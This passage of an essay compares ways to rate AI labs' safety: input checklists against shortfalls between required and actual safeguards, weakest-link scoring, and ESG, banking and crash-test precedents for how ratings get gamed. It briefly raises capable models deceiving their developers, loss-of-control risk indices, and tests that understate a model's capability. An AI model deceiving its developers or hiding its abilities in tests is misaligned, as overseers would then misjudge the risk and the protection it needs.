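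Scorers also have to decide whether to give credit for protection beyond the requirement. If Lab B raised its misuse safeguards from level 2 to level 4, it would have six levels in total against a requirement of five. An uncapped ratio would give it 120%, even though the security of its weights would still be one level too low. Capping the credit in each area at the requirement, in keeping with IEC 62443's separate targets, would leave Lab B at 80%.

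Protection beyond what a model requires is still valuable, because the requirement may be too low, especially if the lab's capability tests missed something, and the next model will probably need more. A lab with this margin can also better withstand the failure of one safeguard. The rater can recognise the margin by publishing it separately beside the score, so that it doesn't hide a shortfall elsewhere.

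### When the weakest area should decide

Misuse safeguards and weight security protect against different routes to the same harm, and an attacker can choose the easier route. The worst shortfall is therefore a better measure across these routes than an average.

Grading by the weakest safeguard works poorly when safeguards protect the same route in layers. If one filter misses 10% of dangerous requests and another independently misses 20%, together they miss only 2%. A rater who graded the pair by the weaker filter would badly underestimate it.

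The Future of Life Institute scores each company by averaging its domain grades. Using the lowest domain grade instead changes the Summer 2026 results. As a compromise, the last column gives the mean of each company's two lowest domain grades on the institute's grade-point scale.

| Company | Published average | Lowest domain | Mean of two lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | 1.80 |
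| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | 1.65 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | 1.35 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | 0.35 |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | 0 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | 0 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | 0 |

If each company is graded by its lowest score, six of the nine fail. Meta drops to the same grade as Mistral, though Meta's average is four times Mistral's. The tie at the top between Anthropic and OpenAI comes from rounding. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic leads every domain except risk assessment, so its unrounded score for existential safety must be higher than OpenAI's.

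For all nine companies, existential safety is the lowest domain or ties for lowest. Grading by the minimum would therefore ignore the other five domains and rank companies only on their plans for future systems. That might be reasonable for someone who thinks those plans matter most, but a business customer would learn very little about current products.

The institute's domains also aren't alternative routes to a single harm. A company that shares too little information makes outside scrutiny harder, but that doesn't help a criminal get past an output filter. The weakest-link rule makes more sense within a domain, for safeguards whose failure directly exposes people to danger. The rule also means that one mistaken grade can decide the whole score. Averaging the two lowest domain scores reduces that problem a little and still separates Meta from the five companies below it.

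*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a proposal for producing evidence under the EU's Code of Practice, applies the weakest-link rule at the level of individual test items. Its pipeline tests a model on each item under several conditions and can either average all the results or keep only the worst result for each item. Suppose a model scores 100, 100 and 10 on one item, and 80 under all three conditions on another. Averaging all the results gives 75. Averaging only the worst results, 10 and 80, gives 45.

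The worst-case version shows how badly a model can behave when someone finds the right way to ask. But the dashboard averages these worst results across a group of items, so a model that fails disastrously on one item in a hundred could still get a high score. A rater who thinks one such failure could cause a catastrophe would have to report the lowest item score separately.

### What investors' ratings do with exposure

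Investment researchers have long scored companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks by comparing each company's exposure to a risk with how well it manages that risk.

Sustainalytics, which belongs to the research company Morningstar, calls its result unmanaged risk. It first estimates a company's exposure and how much of that exposure any company could manage. An airline, for example, can buy more efficient aircraft, but it can't yet fly most of its routes without burning fuel. The basic calculation is:

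unmanaged risk = exposure − (exposure × manageable share × management score)

Suppose an oil company has a risk exposure of 50, of which 80% is manageable, and a management score of 60%. It manages 24 points of risk and leaves 26 unmanaged. A software company has an exposure of 20, of which 90% is manageable, and a management score of 30%. It manages 5.4 points and leaves 14.6. The software company manages much less of its risk but gets a better rating, just as Lab B rates better than Lab A.

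The manageable share would be useful in AI ratings. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a very capable model won't deceive its developers, so some of that risk would remain even at a lab that did everything anyone could suggest. A checklist would give that lab full marks, while Sustainalytics' formula would include the unmanageable risk in its score. This reflects the danger better but may seem harsh to the lab.

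MSCI, an American company best known for its stock-market indices, uses a difference instead of a product. In the version of its method current in the early 2020s, it scored exposure and management from 0 to 10 for each environmental or social issue and combined them as follows, with results limited to the range from 0 to 10:

score = 7 − (exposure − management)

MSCI treated any exposure below 2 as 2. A company with an exposure of 9 and a management score of 7 got 5 points, while one with an exposure of 3 and a management score of 3 got 7. The first company scored lower despite its stronger management because it faced much more risk.

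Two details of this formula are relevant to scoring AI labs. First, a company whose management matches its exposure gets 7 and can gain up to three more points for going further, so spare protection earns limited credit. Second, a company with almost no exposure and no management gets 5. A score based only on how far management falls short of exposure would give that company full marks for having a harmless business, even though it was careless.

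MSCI then adjusted companies' overall scores relative to others in the same industry. This would work badly for AI labs, because a purely relative score sets no minimum standard. Both raters also measure risks to a company's own finances, so an AI rater would have to widen exposure to include harm to everyone, as it would with the loss in Gordon and Loeb's formula.

### Combining capability with safety tests

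Concordia AI's Risk Index is the closest equivalent for AI models. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and appears to combine a model's results on tests of dangerous capabilities with its results on safety tests. The simplest index of this type would multiply a model's capability score by the share of attacks that get past its safeguards. A model with a capability score of 80 whose safeguards stop 90% of attacks would get 8, and one with a score of 30 whose safeguards stop 70% would get 9. The more capable model would be rated slightly less risky because its safeguards are better.

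Concordia AI's results for the third quarter of 2025 were similar. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk indices in all four areas, even though they were among the most capable models. Grok's index for loss of control rose sharply, as did the index for biological risks of Tencent's Hunyuan. So labs with powerful models don't necessarily come last when a rater takes capability into account. Over the previous year, the highest index for any model had risen by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

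Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, a few weeks after Concordia AI launched the second version of its platform, the newsletter reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Part of that increase may come from how the index treats the threshold, because a score with a built-in threshold can jump when a model's ability rises only slightly. Scores from the two versions of the platform also may not be directly comparable.

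Concordia AI works with developers as well as monitoring them. Five of its staff and three from the developer Z.ai contributed to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). This collaboration is a reason to publish the scoring formula and the underlying test results so that others can recalculate the scores, though it doesn't mean the scores are biased.

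*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* does give its formula. It takes a safety score s and a measure of general capability c, both out of 100, and lets the reader choose a weight w between 0 and 1:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

The score depends only on safety when w is 0 and only on capability when w is 1, in which case the least capable model ranks first. Suppose a frontier model has s = 90 and c = 80, and a weaker model has s = 60 and c = 30.

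| Weight on capability (w) | Frontier model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 62 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 42 | 65 |
| 1 | 20 | 70 |

The two models swap ranks at a weight of about 0.24. Readers who can choose the weight can see how much the ranking depends on it, which they couldn't see from a single published score.

But this formula penalises capability even when the safeguards are perfect. At w = 0.5, raising the frontier model's safety score from 90 to 100 would lift its result only from 42 to 45, still far behind the weaker model, whose safeguards are mediocre. If the score instead measured the shortfall between required and actual safeguards, the frontier model would lose no points once its safeguards matched its capabilities. The dashboard also measures capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which covers general ability, so it would overstate the biological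 risk of a model that is excellent at mathematics but knows little about pathogens.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, avoids a combined number altogether. Shanghai AI Lab (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested 18 models and placed each area of risk in a coloured zone:

- Green means that developers can release a model normally and keep monitoring it.
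- Yellow means that they must strengthen its safeguards and control its release.
- Red means that they must suspend development or release until they have reduced the risk.

No model reached the red zone, and none left the green zone for cyberattacks or automated AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. A model's zone determines what its developer is required to do, but the test results don't show whether the developer did it. To find a shortfall, a rater would have to check whether the developer of each yellow-zone model had strengthened its safeguards.

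The laboratory bases this work on what it calls the AI-45° Law, a framework for balancing safety and capability that also guides the 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. On a graph with capability along the bottom and safety up the side, a 45-degree line joins the points where the two scores are equal. The vertical distance from a model up to the line would measure its safety shortfall only if one point of safety offset exactly one point of capability. Changing the units of either test would move models across the line.

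### Ranges instead of single figures

A precise score can overstate what a rater knows. If the required level of protection is between R₁ and R₂, and the actual level is between C₁ and C₂, the shortfall is between max(0, R₁ − C₂) and max(0, R₂ − C₁). For example, if Lab A needs level 4 or 5 for weight security and has level 2 or 3, its shortfall is one to three levels.

Using best guesses also makes shortfalls look too small on average. Suppose a lab needs level 2 and the rater thinks it is equally likely to have level 1, 2 or 3. The best guess is level 2, so the calculated shortfall is zero. But there is a one-in-three chance that the lab is a level short, and the equal chance that it is a level above the requirement doesn't offset this, because the extra level adds no safety. The expected shortfall is therefore a third of a level. A rater who reports a shortfall of zero should also give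 the chance that it is wrong.

Missing evidence should be treated the same way. A rater of the three labs might, like the Future of Life Institute, have no evidence about weight security. Leaving weight security out would give Lab B a perfect score and halve Lab A's shortfall. Counting every unknown as zero would penalize labs for secrecy even when it is justified.

Because weight security is unknown, Lab A's total shortfall could be anywhere from 2 to 6, Lab B's from 0 to 2, and Lab C's from 1 to 3. Lab B probably still does best, but the rater can't prove it because the ranges overlap. Publishing the ranges would be less satisfying than publishing a ranking, but it would give Lab B a reason to let an auditor inspect its security.

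The requirement can be just as uncertain. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found company commitments so vague that it was hard to assess whether the planned responses were adequate. Raters will often have to choose R with little help from the lab, so they should publish their choice and show how the score changes if R is one level higher or lower. Shanghai AI Lab dealt with this uncertainty simply for biological and chemical risks, reporting that it couldn't rule out the yellow zone for most models.

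### Safety tests that measure capability

Some safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. A model may give fewer false answers because it knows more facts, or choose the ethical option in a story because it understands the story better. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models and found a high correlation for many of the benchmarks. Developers could therefore present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety.

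If better comprehension alone raises a model's safety result, an input-based score gives capable labs credit they haven't earned. The problem is worse for a requirement-based score because it can hide the gap between required and actual safeguards, which the score is supposed to measure. Suppose that each new generation of models raises the required protection by one level, and that better comprehension alone raises the safety result by one level too. The measured shortfall then stays the same while the real one grows by a level each generation.

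Tests can also make safeguards look weaker than they are. Shanghai AI Lab reported that safety scores for cyberattacks gradually declined among newer models. In its cyber tests, models try to break into servers and produce working exploits, so much of the decline probably reflects better hacking ability. That is good evidence that the models require stronger safeguards. If the rater also counted the decline as weaker protection, the same ability would increase the shortfall twice.

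A rater can check for the problem by comparing many models' scores on each safety test with their scores on a general measure of ability. If the two rise together almost perfectly, the test adds little information about safeguards. Not every test has this flaw. Reasoning models didn't do much better than other models on Concordia AI's safety tests, which they would have done if the tests mainly measured ability.

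A strong correlation doesn't prove that a test is useless, though, because the companies with the most capable models may also build the best safeguards. Testing the same model with its safeguards on and off avoids this problem. The model's underlying abilities are the same in both tests, so any difference in how often it gives dangerous help comes from the safeguards.

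## How each kind of score changes where labs invest

If customers, recruits or regulators look at a score, a lab has a reason to do whatever raises it, and the easiest way to raise it may do little for safety. An input-based score may tempt a lab to add whichever safeguards earn credit most easily, while a requirement-based score may tempt it to make a model look less dangerous than it is.

### Effort goes where the marks are

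In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test results. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and to drill the narrow skills the exam tests.

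In a simplified version with two tasks, the employer pays a bonus of a₁ for each unit of effort on the first task and a₂ for each unit on the second. The worker chooses the efforts t₁ and t₂ that maximise

a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

C is the burden of the work, which depends only on total effort, so an hour on either task is equally tiring. The worker therefore puts extra hours into whichever task has the higher bonus. If the employer can't measure the second task, a₂ is zero, and a bonus on the first task draws effort away from the second. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for rewarding one task weakens as competing tasks become harder to measure. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, provided that people will do some useful work without a bonus.

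Raters don't pay labs, but Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety may help a company attract customers and staff, and may give it more influence over future regulation. Outsiders can read a lab's safety framework, but they can't see how well the lab guards its model weights. If the same managers and engineers are responsible for both, a rating that rewards the framework could leave the weights less secure. If the rating persuades the lab to increase its safety budget, however, both could improve. The risk described in the model therefore applies mainly to labs whose safety staff are already stretched.

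Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two remedies that don't depend on better measurement. An employer can restrict the activities that compete for a worker's attention, or give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. A lab could have one team deal with raters so that its security engineers don't have to. A government could set minimum security by law, so that security, the most important unmeasured safeguard, didn't depend on reputation.

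### What a lab gets for its money

An input-based score gives labs an incentive to start with the safeguards that earn the most points per dollar. If a written policy is worth two points and costs $100,000, and a security programme is worth ten points and costs $100 million, the policy earns 20 points per million dollars and the security programme earns 0.1. A lab that cares only about its score will write the policy first, even if the security programme would prevent far more harm.

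A lab can reduce a shortfall by adding protection, deploying less capability, or persuading the rater that its models require less protection. The imaginary Lab A has misuse safeguards at level 3 but needs level 4, weight security at level 2 but needs level 4, and safeguards on internal use at level 2 but needs level 3. The table below gives invented costs for five things Lab A could do, each starting from these levels.

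| What Lab A does | Cost | Input total | Total shortfall | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Raises internal safeguards to level 3 | $30 million | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Raises internal safeguards to level 4 | $50 million | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Raises weight security to level 3 | $200 million | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Sells only to vetted customers, which lowers the misuse requirement to 3 | $100 million in lost sales | 7 | 3 | 2 |
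| Convinces the rater that its weights need only level 3 | Almost nothing | 7 | 3 | 1 |

If the rater adds up inputs, Lab A gets the most for its money by raising internal safeguards to level 4, one level above what it needs. If the rater adds up shortfalls, the cheapest real improvement is to raise them only to level 3. Only a score based on the worst shortfall gives Lab A a reason to spend $200 million on weight security, where its gap is largest. Vetting customers also makes the public safer, but it adds nothing to the input total because the rater counts it as a change in deployment. The last option improves the score as much as spending $200 million on security does, but it leaves the weights just as easy to steal.

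A requirement-based score could also make a lab hesitate before it releases a stronger model, because the model would require safeguards the lab has not yet built. The effect would probably be small unless a regulator or a large customer attached consequences to the score, since ratings alone are unlikely to outweigh the income from a frontier model.

### Polluters and car makers

Some of the best evidence that ratings change how companies behave comes from studies of pollution. KLD, a research firm, rated companies' environmental records for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible companies. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred firms, taking advantage of KLD's decision to rate companies it had not covered before. Firms with poor ratings later reduced their toxic emissions more than firms with good ratings or none, according to Chicago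 Booth Review's *One way to tame polluters* (2015). Chatterji and Toffel had predicted that the response would be strongest where improvement was cheap or the firm expected to gain more from it.

The expansion makes this a better test than most, because the newly rated firms hadn't asked for a rating. But KLD didn't assign poor ratings at random. The worst firms had the most room to improve, and some would probably have improved anyway after an unusually bad year, so the comparison may overstate the ratings' effect. Chicago Booth Review describes later research suggesting that ratings also affect the peers of rated firms. If unrated firms cleaned up too, the comparison understates the effect.

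A good rating may even reduce effort. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that companies cut their charitable giving by about a quarter after the ratings firm KLD recognised them as generous. Giving to charity differs from preventing a catastrophe, but the result is a reason to doubt that praise always encourages more of the behaviour it rewards.

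KLD's ratings also provide evidence on whether credit for good practices predicts later harm, because KLD listed each company's environmental strengths and concerns separately. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007) found that firms with more concerns had slightly more pollution and more violations in later years, while strengths didn't accurately predict either. An input-based score mostly credits strengths. But KLD's concerns summarized past performance well, which makes them closer to outcomes than to shortfalls, so the study doesn't show that a requirement-based score would predict harm any better.

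Companies can tailor their products closely to a test, as car makers have done. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, introduced a test in which only the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 mph. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response, and that nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned the top rating, "good".

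IIHS then took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating there. Three would have been acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger side than on the driver's side. Two other models looked symmetrical even with their bumper covers off, but their makers had probably strengthened only the side that IIHS tested.

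The makers weren't necessarily being cynical. IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models sooner, since every car has a driver but many have no front passenger. IIHS also ran two of the SUVs through an older test with a wider overlap, and each protected both sides about equally well. It noted that manufacturers that sell worldwide have to strengthen both sides for that test, because countries where people drive on the left run it on the other side.

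IIHS later introduced a passenger-side rating. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that by 2023, virtually every vehicle it tested earned a good rating on both sides. When the programme began, only about 10% earned a good rating on the driver's side. Drivers of cars with a good rating were also 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a poor one, after adjustments for the type and weight of the vehicle and the driver's characteristics. Some of that difference may be due to other safety advantages of well-rated cars rather than their crash structure.

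The IIHS crash test is the most encouraging precedent for AI raters, because carmakers designed their cars to do well on it and people still became safer. It worked partly because it closely resembled a real crash, and partly because IIHS checked the side of the car it hadn't been testing and then began to rate that side too. An AI rater could similarly test a lab's less visible products, such as its tools for businesses, without announcing in advance which ones.

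### Three editions of the transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the longest-running AI ratings. It scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose, and its third edition came out in December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes how all three editions worked.

| Edition | Average score | Evidence | Indicators |
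|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | Public information, collected by the index team | The original 100 |
| 2024 | 58 | Reports from the companies | The same 100 |
| 2025 | 41 | Reports from seven companies, and the team's own research on six | 55 new, 36 altered, 9 unchanged |

The 21-point rise between the first two editions looks like strong evidence that the index worked. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the index, "in tandem with other interventions", improves transparency. Some companies set up internal processes to handle the index. Every company scored in both editions published new information, and the companies' reports contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

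But the team had also changed its method. In 2023 it searched for information itself, while in 2024 it asked the companies for reports, so a company could gain points just by reporting facts it had never announced. Several, for example, stated for the first time that they used no human labour to create training data. The mix of companies was also different, and governments were working on disclosure rules at the time. The request for reports probably caused much of the new disclosure. How much more open the companies would have become without the index is unknown.

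The fall in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. The team replaced or altered 91 of the 100 indicators and made several of them stricter. It also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and all four were below average. Without them the average would have been about 49. Some of the decline was real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025, although the index still covered both.

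The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One that declined said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell mainly to other businesses, though the three top scorers all do so. Mistral, which submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, lost 37 points, while Meta, which submitted one both times, lost 29.

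Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from an excellent one. This fits the pollution study, in which poor ratings had the most effect. A ranking may therefore improve the worst companies more than the best.

### SaferAI's scores, 2024 to 2025

SaferAI published its first ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5, in October 2024 and new ones in July 2025. In the first round, Anthropic scored 2.2 (44%), according to TIME, and Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta, according to Semafor. The July scores and the earlier figures for Meta and xAI come from a TIME article on the second round.

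| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | About 28% | 20% |
| Meta | 14% | 22% |
| xAI | 0% | 18% |

Meta and xAI, which had both started near the bottom, made the largest gains. This is consistent with the pollution study, but a simpler explanation is that both companies wrote safety frameworks between the two rounds. SaferAI's chief executive, Siméon Campos, told Semafor that companies "weren't even writing down their plans" at first. Both companies had promised to write the frameworks at the Seoul summit, five months before SaferAI published its first scores, so the ratings can't have prompted the promise, though they may have influenced what the companies wrote.

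SaferAI had also made its method more detailed and narrowed its scope to the frameworks themselves. That probably hurt Google DeepMind, which Campos said had done some good safety research but made few solid commitments. A company spokesperson replied that the reports didn't account for all of its safety work.

Anthropic's score fell partly because it had dropped its commitment on insider threats shortly before it released Claude 4, which Campos called "very bad process". SaferAI had already cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after it revised its policy in October 2024, according to the Longterm Wiki. That cut didn't stop Anthropic from removing another commitment seven months later, which is weak but direct evidence that a leading lab will accept a lower score when it has other reasons to change its policy.

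### Policies written for marks

A lab can raise an input-based score with documents alone. Early editions of the transparency index awarded a point for any clear description of what a model could do, even one as vague as "text generation". The 2025 edition scores companies on disclosing which capabilities they specifically trained the model to have. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. Such a promise takes little effort to make, and outsiders will struggle to tell when the company has broken it.

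Detailed criteria make a score easier to game. SaferAI publishes suggestions for improvement with all 780 of its marks, and has good reason to, since it wants companies to find and fix specific gaps. But a cynical lab can copy the wording of the suggestions without changing its conduct. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a similar case, a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 after giving her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

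Raters can change the questions each year, as the transparency index did, but then they can't track progress. It would be better to keep a core of indicators fixed and vary the rest. Raters could also check after a year whether a lab has kept the promises that earned it credit, and withdraw the credit if it hasn't.

### Making a model look less dangerous

Under a requirement-based score, a lab gains from a low estimate of what its models can do. The simplest way to get one is weak elicitation, which means making too little effort to bring out a model's full capability in a test. Anthropic acknowledged in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that it might have got slightly better results on some tests with standard techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Taking the best of several attempts can make a large difference,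 because a model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten.

Anthropic volunteered this information and said its models were still well short of the danger thresholds. There is no sign that it held back on purpose. But a lab that did would publish similar results, and a rater who used them would set the requirement too low.

Labs can also define a threat narrowly, as Meta does by reserving its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If two companies with such a rule released equally dangerous models, both could avoid the highest level. Williams and colleagues warn that Meta may release some models below that level with weaker protection, because it weighs benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release them. Other companies that compare themselves with Meta could then weaken their own protection.

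A third method is to leave a capable model out of the assessment. A score limited to public products would give a lab a reason to keep its strongest model for its own staff. Restricting the model to staff reduces misuse by customers, but not the risk of theft or sabotage. Anthropic chose to disclose its unreleased Model 2. If another lab kept such a model secret, a rater would probably not know the assessment was incomplete.

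Some labs haven't tested enough to produce an estimate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, out of seven companies, reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological terrorism. One reviewer complained that even these three usually didn't explain how a test result related to the risk. If a rater counted only the dangers a lab had found, the other four companies would benefit from not testing. The rater should instead assume that an untested model is as dangerous as tested models of similar general ability. A lab could then lower its requirement only with good evidence that its model is weaker.

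### How banks understated their risks

Banks have long faced a similar temptation, and researchers have measured how they responded. A bank must hold capital, such as shareholders' money, to absorb losses. The amount depends on its risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Under the Basel II rules, which European countries began to apply in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate the risk, with their supervisors' approval. A lower estimate meant a bank needed less capital.

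In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), Behn, Haselmann and Vig compared German banks' estimates of default rates with actual defaults. Banks moved to model-based regulation in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the old and new rules. The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the new rules had lower risk weights than loans under the old rules, yet more of them defaulted. Banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and left it out of the figures they gave supervisors.

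*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2014) found a similar pattern more widely, across 115 banks in 21 countries. Risk-weighted assets fell as a share of total assets once supervisors had approved a bank's own models. The effect was particularly strong at banks short of capital, which had the most to gain from a low estimate of risk. By the same logic, someone rating AI labs should look hardest at those that have expensive gaps to close or that report just enough protection to meet their needs.

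The comparison is imperfect because banks were avoiding a costly legal requirement, while AI labs risk only a worse score. Labs therefore face less temptation for now, but it will grow if governments penalize shortfalls. Labs' errors would also be harder to detect, because researchers could expose the banks' errors by waiting to see which loans went bad, and nobody can check an estimate of catastrophic risk that way. A lab's own capability tests therefore need outside checks even more than a bank's models do.

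### Are requirement-based scores unfair to frontier labs?

The leading labs could object that a shortfall leaves out much of the good they do. Anthropic, for example, earned its best mark from AI Lab Watch for boosting safety research. That research can help other companies protect their models, but it reduces Anthropic's own shortfall only when Anthropic puts the results into practice. Customers might also respond to a low score by switching to a weaker competitor with no safety staff, whose models could be just as dangerous a year later.

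The opposing argument is that frontier labs chose to build dangerous models and earn money from them, while the public bears most of the risk. A factory that stores a lot of poisonous gas needs stronger protection than one that stores a little, and few people would call that unfair. A lab can also avoid the penalty entirely by closing the gaps in its safeguards.

This second argument is stronger if the score is meant to show danger. The same score would be an unfair judgement of a lab's effort or good faith, so a rater should report the lab's research and other contributions separately. The labs have a better complaint if the rater relies on the labs' own tests, because the companies that look hardest for dangers would get the highest requirements. The rater can remove most of that unfairness by assuming that untested models are dangerous.

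### Do input-based scores shelter the leaders?

An input-based score can stay flat or rise while a lab's models become much more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a score of 2.64 in July 2025 and 2.66 in July 2026. During that year, the company built Mythos, which can find and exploit flaws in most major software. Readers can't tell from the two scores whether Anthropic's protection kept up with the added danger.

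According to Axios, the 2026 reviewers thought that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier pledges to pause. Yet all four scored higher overall than in July 2025, by between 0.02 and 0.26 points. The smaller differences may mean nothing, because the panel and the indicators had changed. A reader who saw only the totals would not know that the reviewers thought the pledges had weakened.

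Even the leaders scored low, though. The best grade was a C+, and no company got more than 35% from SaferAI in July 2025. Input-based ratings also drew attention to failures that a shortfall score might have missed. For example, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 without safety information, which Campos called an "egregious failure", although the model may have been adequately protected.

The ranking shields labs from pressure more than the grades do. Anthropic can accurately advertise that it came first, even with a C+. If poor ratings have the most effect on companies, as the pollution study suggests, ranking labs by the safeguards they have built puts the least pressure on the labs with the most safeguards, which also tend to have the most capable models. Publishing how far each lab's safeguards fall short of what its models require, beside the ranking, would add pressure where the danger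 is greatest without penalizing labs that have no shortfall.

### Should labs get credit for building early?

A score based on the safeguards a lab has built rewards it for building level 4 security when its models require only level 3. A score based on how far a lab falls short of what its models require gives no credit for the extra level, even though the lab will be ready if its next model needs level 4.

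Stelling and colleagues argue for preparing early because AI capabilities can improve suddenly and some harms could be irreversible or global. Aviation became safer partly by learning from accidents, but a lab may not get a second chance after a catastrophe. They therefore want companies to specify safeguards in advance and leave a margin of safety in their thresholds. The need for early preparation is clearest for weight security, because it takes so long to build.

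Early safeguards can also waste money. A lab may protect against an attack that never comes, or install a filter that new jailbreaks soon defeat. Credit for preparation may also reward promises more than work, a problem that came up when Stein-Perlman and his readers discussed conditional criteria. After Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, GovAI concluded that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

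Giving labs credit for preparation hasn't been enough to make them prepare. AI Lab Watch gives 12% of its total weight to preparation for extreme security, so full marks in that category would have more than tripled Meta's overall score of 5%. Yet in July 2025 no company scored more than 5% in the category. Preparing for extreme security costs far more than a few points on an independent website are worth to a large company.

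A requirement-based score can reward early work without giving credit for every extra safeguard. The rater compares today's protection with what the lab will need by the time it could finish building more:

future shortfall = max(0, R(t + L) − C(t))

The future shortfall is R(t + L) − C(t), where t is today, L is how long the safeguard takes to build, R(t + L) is the protection required at the end of that time, and C(t) is the protection in force now. Suppose better security takes two years to build and a lab's models will need level 4 within eighteen months. If the lab is at level 3, it has no shortfall today but a future shortfall of one level. If it is already at level 4, it has neither. For a filter that takes two weeks to install, the future shortfall is almost the same as today's, so the lab gains nothing by building it years ahead.

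The forecast is the weak point, because a lab could claim that its next model will be only slightly more capable, just as it could understate what its current model can do. A rater could instead base the forecast on the recent progress of all the leading labs, and allow a lower forecast only if a lab publicly committed to stay below a stated capability for the whole period.
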